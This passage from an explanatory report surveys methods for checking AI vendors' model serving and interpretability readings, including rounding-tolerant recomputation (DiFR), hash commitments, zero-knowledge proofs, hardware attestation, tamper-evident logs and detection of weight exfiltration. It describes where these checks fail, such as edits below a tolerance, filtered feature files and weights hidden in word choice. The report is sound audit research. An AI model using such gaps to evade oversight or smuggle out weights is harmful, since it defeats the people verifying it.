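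That figure is too optimistic if a vendor falsifies whole batches, the groups of requests that a server processes together. The 3,200 requests come from only 50 batches of 64, and if 0.1% of batches are falsified, checking 50 gives a 5% chance of catching one. An inspector would do better to check single requests from many different batches.

### Rounding and how much difference to accept

Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, it rounds away each small number and gets 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01.

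A language model adds thousands of products at a time, in an order that depends on the chip, the software and the number of requests in the batch. *DiFR* cites a test in which a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters answered the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different texts, even though it always chose the most probable token.

An inspector who insisted on identical numbers would therefore accuse honest vendors. Accepting small differences avoids this but lets a dishonest vendor make small changes undetected. Suppose the inspector recomputes the features for "Bridge" in the opening example and accepts differences of up to 0.05. The inspector would notice if the vendor dropped feature B, which has a strength of 0.5, but not if it dropped a feature weaker than 0.05.

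The *DiFR* researchers set the tolerance by experiment. They ran the same model on different chips and with different software, measured how far these honest runs differed, and flagged only larger differences. They developed two checks:

- **Token-DiFR** relies on the fact that "random" sampling is almost repeatable if both sides use the same seed. The inspector feeds the provider's text back into a trusted copy of the model and measures how strongly the copy would have preferred a different token at each position. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The check needed 300 tokens to detect almost perfectly that a provider had rounded the weights to 4 bits, and it costs the provider nothing extra.
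- **Activation-DiFR** also needs a fingerprint from the provider, which multiplies the activation by a small random matrix that both sides know. With the activation (3, 1) and a matrix consisting of the single row (0.6, 0.8), the fingerprint is 2.6. If the activation were (3, 0), it would be 1.8. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit rounding. When both sides used the same kind of chip, even a subtler change took less than one byte per token to detect.

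Results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest model tested at 30 billion parameters, depended heavily on which runs counted as honest. One widely used software package differed from the others about as much as a deliberately compressed memory format did, so the researchers left it out of their main baseline. Even with that package excluded, the standard Token-DiFR score couldn't detect a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 when the baseline included runs from different chips.

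A provider can't produce a valid fingerprint without running the right model, so it gains nothing by substituting a cheaper one. But a vendor that wants to hide a finding could run the right model, return a correct fingerprint and still send the researcher an edited list of features. The inspector therefore has to check the readings the researcher received as well as the fingerprint.

Other researchers have tried to remove the noise. According to Cankaya, Thinking Machines Lab's 2025 routines give the same result whatever the batch size, but they slow the system by about 20%. DeepSeek reported in 2026 that its routines for DeepSeek-V4 add little overhead.

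Cankaya found that ordinary software is often already repeatable. Two runs agreed to the last bit if they used the same type of chip, weights, software versions, batch size and way of dividing the model among chips. The exceptions were a few routines that add numbers in whatever order they arrive. Vendors know most of these settings, so they would only need to start recording the batch size at each step.

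Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary CPU. For one attention block of Qwen3-4B, it predicted 71 million intermediate numbers without error. The program covers only Nvidia chips and doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token and include most frontier models. But repeated runs on real chips agreed exactly for larger models of this kind, including GLM-4.6. When results agree exactly, the inspector doesn't have to allow for small differences, so the vendor couldn't drop even the weakest feature unnoticed.

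### Committing to the files in advance

An inspector who arrives two years after a study needs the files that the study used. The vendor could prepare for this by publishing cryptographic hashes of the checkpoint, the SAE, the labels and the list of removed features on the day it opens a feature tool. A hash is a short code that changes if any part of the file changes, and it doesn't reveal the weights. An inspector could later use the hashes to confirm that the files are the original ones.

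A vendor can also commit to the numbers it computes. To build a Merkle tree, it hashes each number, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, is left. If there are eight numbers, the vendor can later prove that a particular number was among them by revealing it and three hashes.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a quick check. The server commits to every activation it computed for a query. The client picks a random output value and recomputes it from the committed weights and the values that feed into it. The client then picks one of those values at random and repeats the step until the path reaches the input. Checking random values without following a path would work less well, because differences between two models tended to appear only in the later layers.

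In experiments on Llama-2-7B and a small image classifier, the check never passed a model that behaved very differently from the promised one. It took the server milliseconds, while earlier cryptographic proofs took minutes. But the check offers no comparable assurance against a model that behaves almost like the promised one. It also reveals the weights and activations along each path, which makes it hard to use with a closed model.

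The same check would work for an SAE, whose encoder uses the same kind of arithmetic. If the vendor published the whole encoder and returned the full activation with each reading, the researcher could recompute every feature and would have to trust the vendor only about the activation.

### Proofs that keep the weights secret

A zero-knowledge proof of inference can show, without revealing the weights, that an output came from the model the vendor committed to. A check on matrix multiplication illustrates the principle. Suppose someone says that C is the product of two large matrices A and B. The verifier picks a random list of numbers r and compares A × (B × r) with C × r. This takes much less work than multiplying A by B, and if C is wrong, the two results almost always differ. Proof systems apply tests of this kind to every step of the model, using numbers that the vendor has committed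 to but never shows.

Until recently this was far too slow for large models. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) cites an earlier system, zkLLM, that took up to 15 minutes to prove one inference of a 13-billion-parameter model. On a CPU, a prover in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) managed about 57 tokens a minute for a model with 0.27 billion parameters. Newer systems are much faster:

- **Sable.** Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proved all 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B on one GPU in 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens. This was 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and cost 6.4 cents. The proof covers the whole reply, including the random sampling, and takes 19 seconds to check on one CPU core. But it isn't zero-knowledge, and roughly 20,000 proofs would reveal the weights, so it suits open models.
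- **FlashProve.** Anthropic's system handles the largest model so far, Llama 4 Maverick, with 400.7 billion parameters. It hides the weights and, according to Solberg, proves about 111 tokens a second on one H100 chip. By default each proof checks only the next token after a stretch of 1,024 tokens. It doesn't check random sampling, and a reply that the vendor has cut short still passes as a shorter reply.
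- **Sampled proofs.** *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reduces the work by proving only some layers. It reached Llama-2-70B, though in a single run.

Sable and FlashProve both replace the model with a version that uses whole-number arithmetic, which avoids disputes over rounding but changes the model's outputs. In Solberg's test on Qwen2.5-32B, the two versions agreed on the most probable next token at 86.3% of positions. A vendor would have to serve the whole-number version to everyone, or the proof would apply to a model the public doesn't use. The activations change too, so an SAE trained on the original model might give different readings on the whole-number version.

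In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to avoid this by checking the ordinary model directly. The vendor commits to the weights, hidden instructions and sampling rule, and later proves that a random sample of the computation is correct to within a set rounding error. This took 450 seconds of GPU time for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. Song also tested parts of the method on models of up to 30 billion parameters.

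The default settings let a vendor skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every reply. These settings can catch a vendor that sends the whole request to a cheaper model, but they are nearly useless against one that alters a few tokens or readings. Lowering the limit to a tenth would make each proof take about 6.6 times as much work.

### Attestation by secure hardware

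Secure hardware provides another kind of evidence. Before the model runs, a special chip hashes the loaded software and weights, then signs the hash with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. The researcher compares the hash with a published reference. The model can then run normally, without the fortyfold overhead of a proof.

Godinot and colleagues point out that researchers have to trust the chip manufacturer instead. According to Song, this means trusting the manufacturer's keys, its firmware, and the chip's resistance to attackers who infer secrets from its timing or power use. The method also requires the vendor to use chips with these functions.

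*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) considers attestation more practical than zero-knowledge proofs for now, but warns of a conflict of interest if the organisation under audit also keeps the list of approved hashes. A vendor that filtered its SAE and added the new file's hash to its own list would pass every check. A regulator or standards body could keep the list instead.

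### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof or an attestation applies to the committed files, and a vendor can choose those files to suit itself. *Hollow-LLM Attack* notes that a proof without a commitment is even weaker, since it shows only that some set of private weights would produce the output. Even with a commitment, researchers would still have three questions.

A vendor could commit to a well-behaved checkpoint and run it for researchers with valid proofs, while running a different one in its chat product. To rule this out, the vendor would also have to provide proofs for ordinary customers' requests. Researchers could then send queries from accounts that don't identify them as researchers and check that the proofs refer to the same commitment. Each proof would also have to cover the chat product's hidden instructions, as Song's does.

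A hash can show that a label hasn't changed, but not that it describes the feature correctly. Ronge and colleagues' "coffee" feature would fire on "coffin", and the proof of that activation would still be valid. Researchers have to test labels themselves, using sentences chosen to prove the labels wrong.

**Has the vendor filtered anything?** If the vendor deletes feature B before committing to the SAE, a proof will correctly show that only A is active on "Bridge". The vendor could instead commit to the full SAE, then prove that it applied only a published filter to each list of active features. Researchers wouldn't see the removed features, but they would know how many there were and when one had been active. They still couldn't tell whether the vendor had trained several SAEs and committed to the most convenient one.

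### Logs that show later changes

Many of the problems in earlier sections came from changes that nobody told researchers about, such as Facebook's emergency measures in the middle of an experiment. A reliable log would help. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes one that records technical changes together with who approved them and why. In one of its examples, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later the bank needs to know which version of the model was running, with which instructions, and who had approved it, but the records are spread over several systems and email threads.

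Each log entry can include a hash of the one before it, which makes tampering visible. If someone edits entry 20, its hash no longer matches the one in entry 21. The vendor could still rebuild the chain from entry 20 onwards, so somebody outside the company has to keep a recent hash.

Ojewale and colleagues provide an open-source Python library for this kind of log and expect it to add little overhead, which should depend much more on the number of changes than on the size of the model. For a feature tool, the log would need to cover the checkpoint, SAE, labels, filters and serving software, as well as the batch sizes needed for exact recomputation. A researcher whose results changed in March could then see whether the vendor had replaced something that month.

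An inspector can't tell from a log alone whether an entry was true when the vendor wrote it, or whether the vendor recorded every change. A log works best with recomputation, because an inspector can rerun a reading with the logged settings and see whether the numbers match. The EU's AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, although these are mainly for regulators, not outside researchers.

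### Public services for open-weight models

Researchers who study open-weight models can avoid the vendor by using a public service such as Neuronpedia or the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which runs users' code with full access to a model's internals. Neither service has Goodfire's or Anthropic's commercial interest in how the models look.

Users still depend on the host, which can replace its labels, as Neuronpedia did. The host can also lose its funding or load the wrong file by mistake. It may also rely on a vendor for the SAE, as Neuronpedia does with Goodfire's filtered SAE.

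Public weights make a host easier to check. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes a protocol that lets a client verify a remote run of Llama 2-70B while storing 179 megabytes, compared with the 140 gigabytes needed to run the model locally. The statistical tests that detected altered Llama endpoints are simpler, but they check only the output text.

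Researchers can also run the same experiment on two hosts. Anchuri and colleagues describe a way to settle a disagreement between them if at least one is honest. Suppose the hosts' final activations for a 64-layer model differ. The researcher compares the activations halfway through the model, then halfway through whichever part contains the first difference, and finds the responsible layer after six comparisons. Rerunning that layer shows which host was wrong. The two hosts have to round in the same way, and the method won't reveal an error they share, such as a mislabelled SAE.

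None of this reaches closed frontier models, because a public service can't run weights it doesn't have.

### Weight theft and cost

Vendors have good reason not to give an outside inspector their weights, which are expensive to produce and easy to copy. The simplest solution is to let the inspector work with the weights inside the company, as the embedded evaluators' agreements do. The recomputation could run on a machine there that outputs only whether the readings match.

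*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a separate, isolated server that reruns the model's replies to look for weights an attacker has hidden in the choice of words. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, this cut the information an attacker could smuggle out to less than 0.5%, so stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The server would also detect faults in the vendor's own system, so a vendor has reasons to build it besides helping outside researchers.

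Zero-knowledge proofs address the objection more fully because the weights never have to leave the vendor's normal servers, but they still need careful design. FlashProve's commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches of proofs before the vendor must replace it. Song warns that if honest runs sometimes fall outside the allowed rounding error, a failure to produce a proof can reveal something about the hidden activations.

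*Beyond Training* (2026) examined four vendors and found that none offered zero-knowledge proofs of inference, which it described as orders of magnitude too expensive for commercial use. This is true if every reply needs a proof, but researchers don't need that many. At Solberg's price, 300 proofs of 4,096 tokens would cost about $19. If a vendor proved one request in 1,000, chosen at random after it had committed to its answers, proofs that cost 50 times as much as normal inference would add only 5% to its computing bill. Each proof would cost more for a frontier model, but the increase would still be 5% if proofs still cost 50 times as much as inference.

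*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports on a meeting about checking AI systems without unrestricted access to their weights, which covered recomputation, zero-knowledge proofs and secure hardware. For a feature tool, a vendor could start by publishing hashes of its files and keeping every version that a published study has used, which would take much less work than any of these methods.
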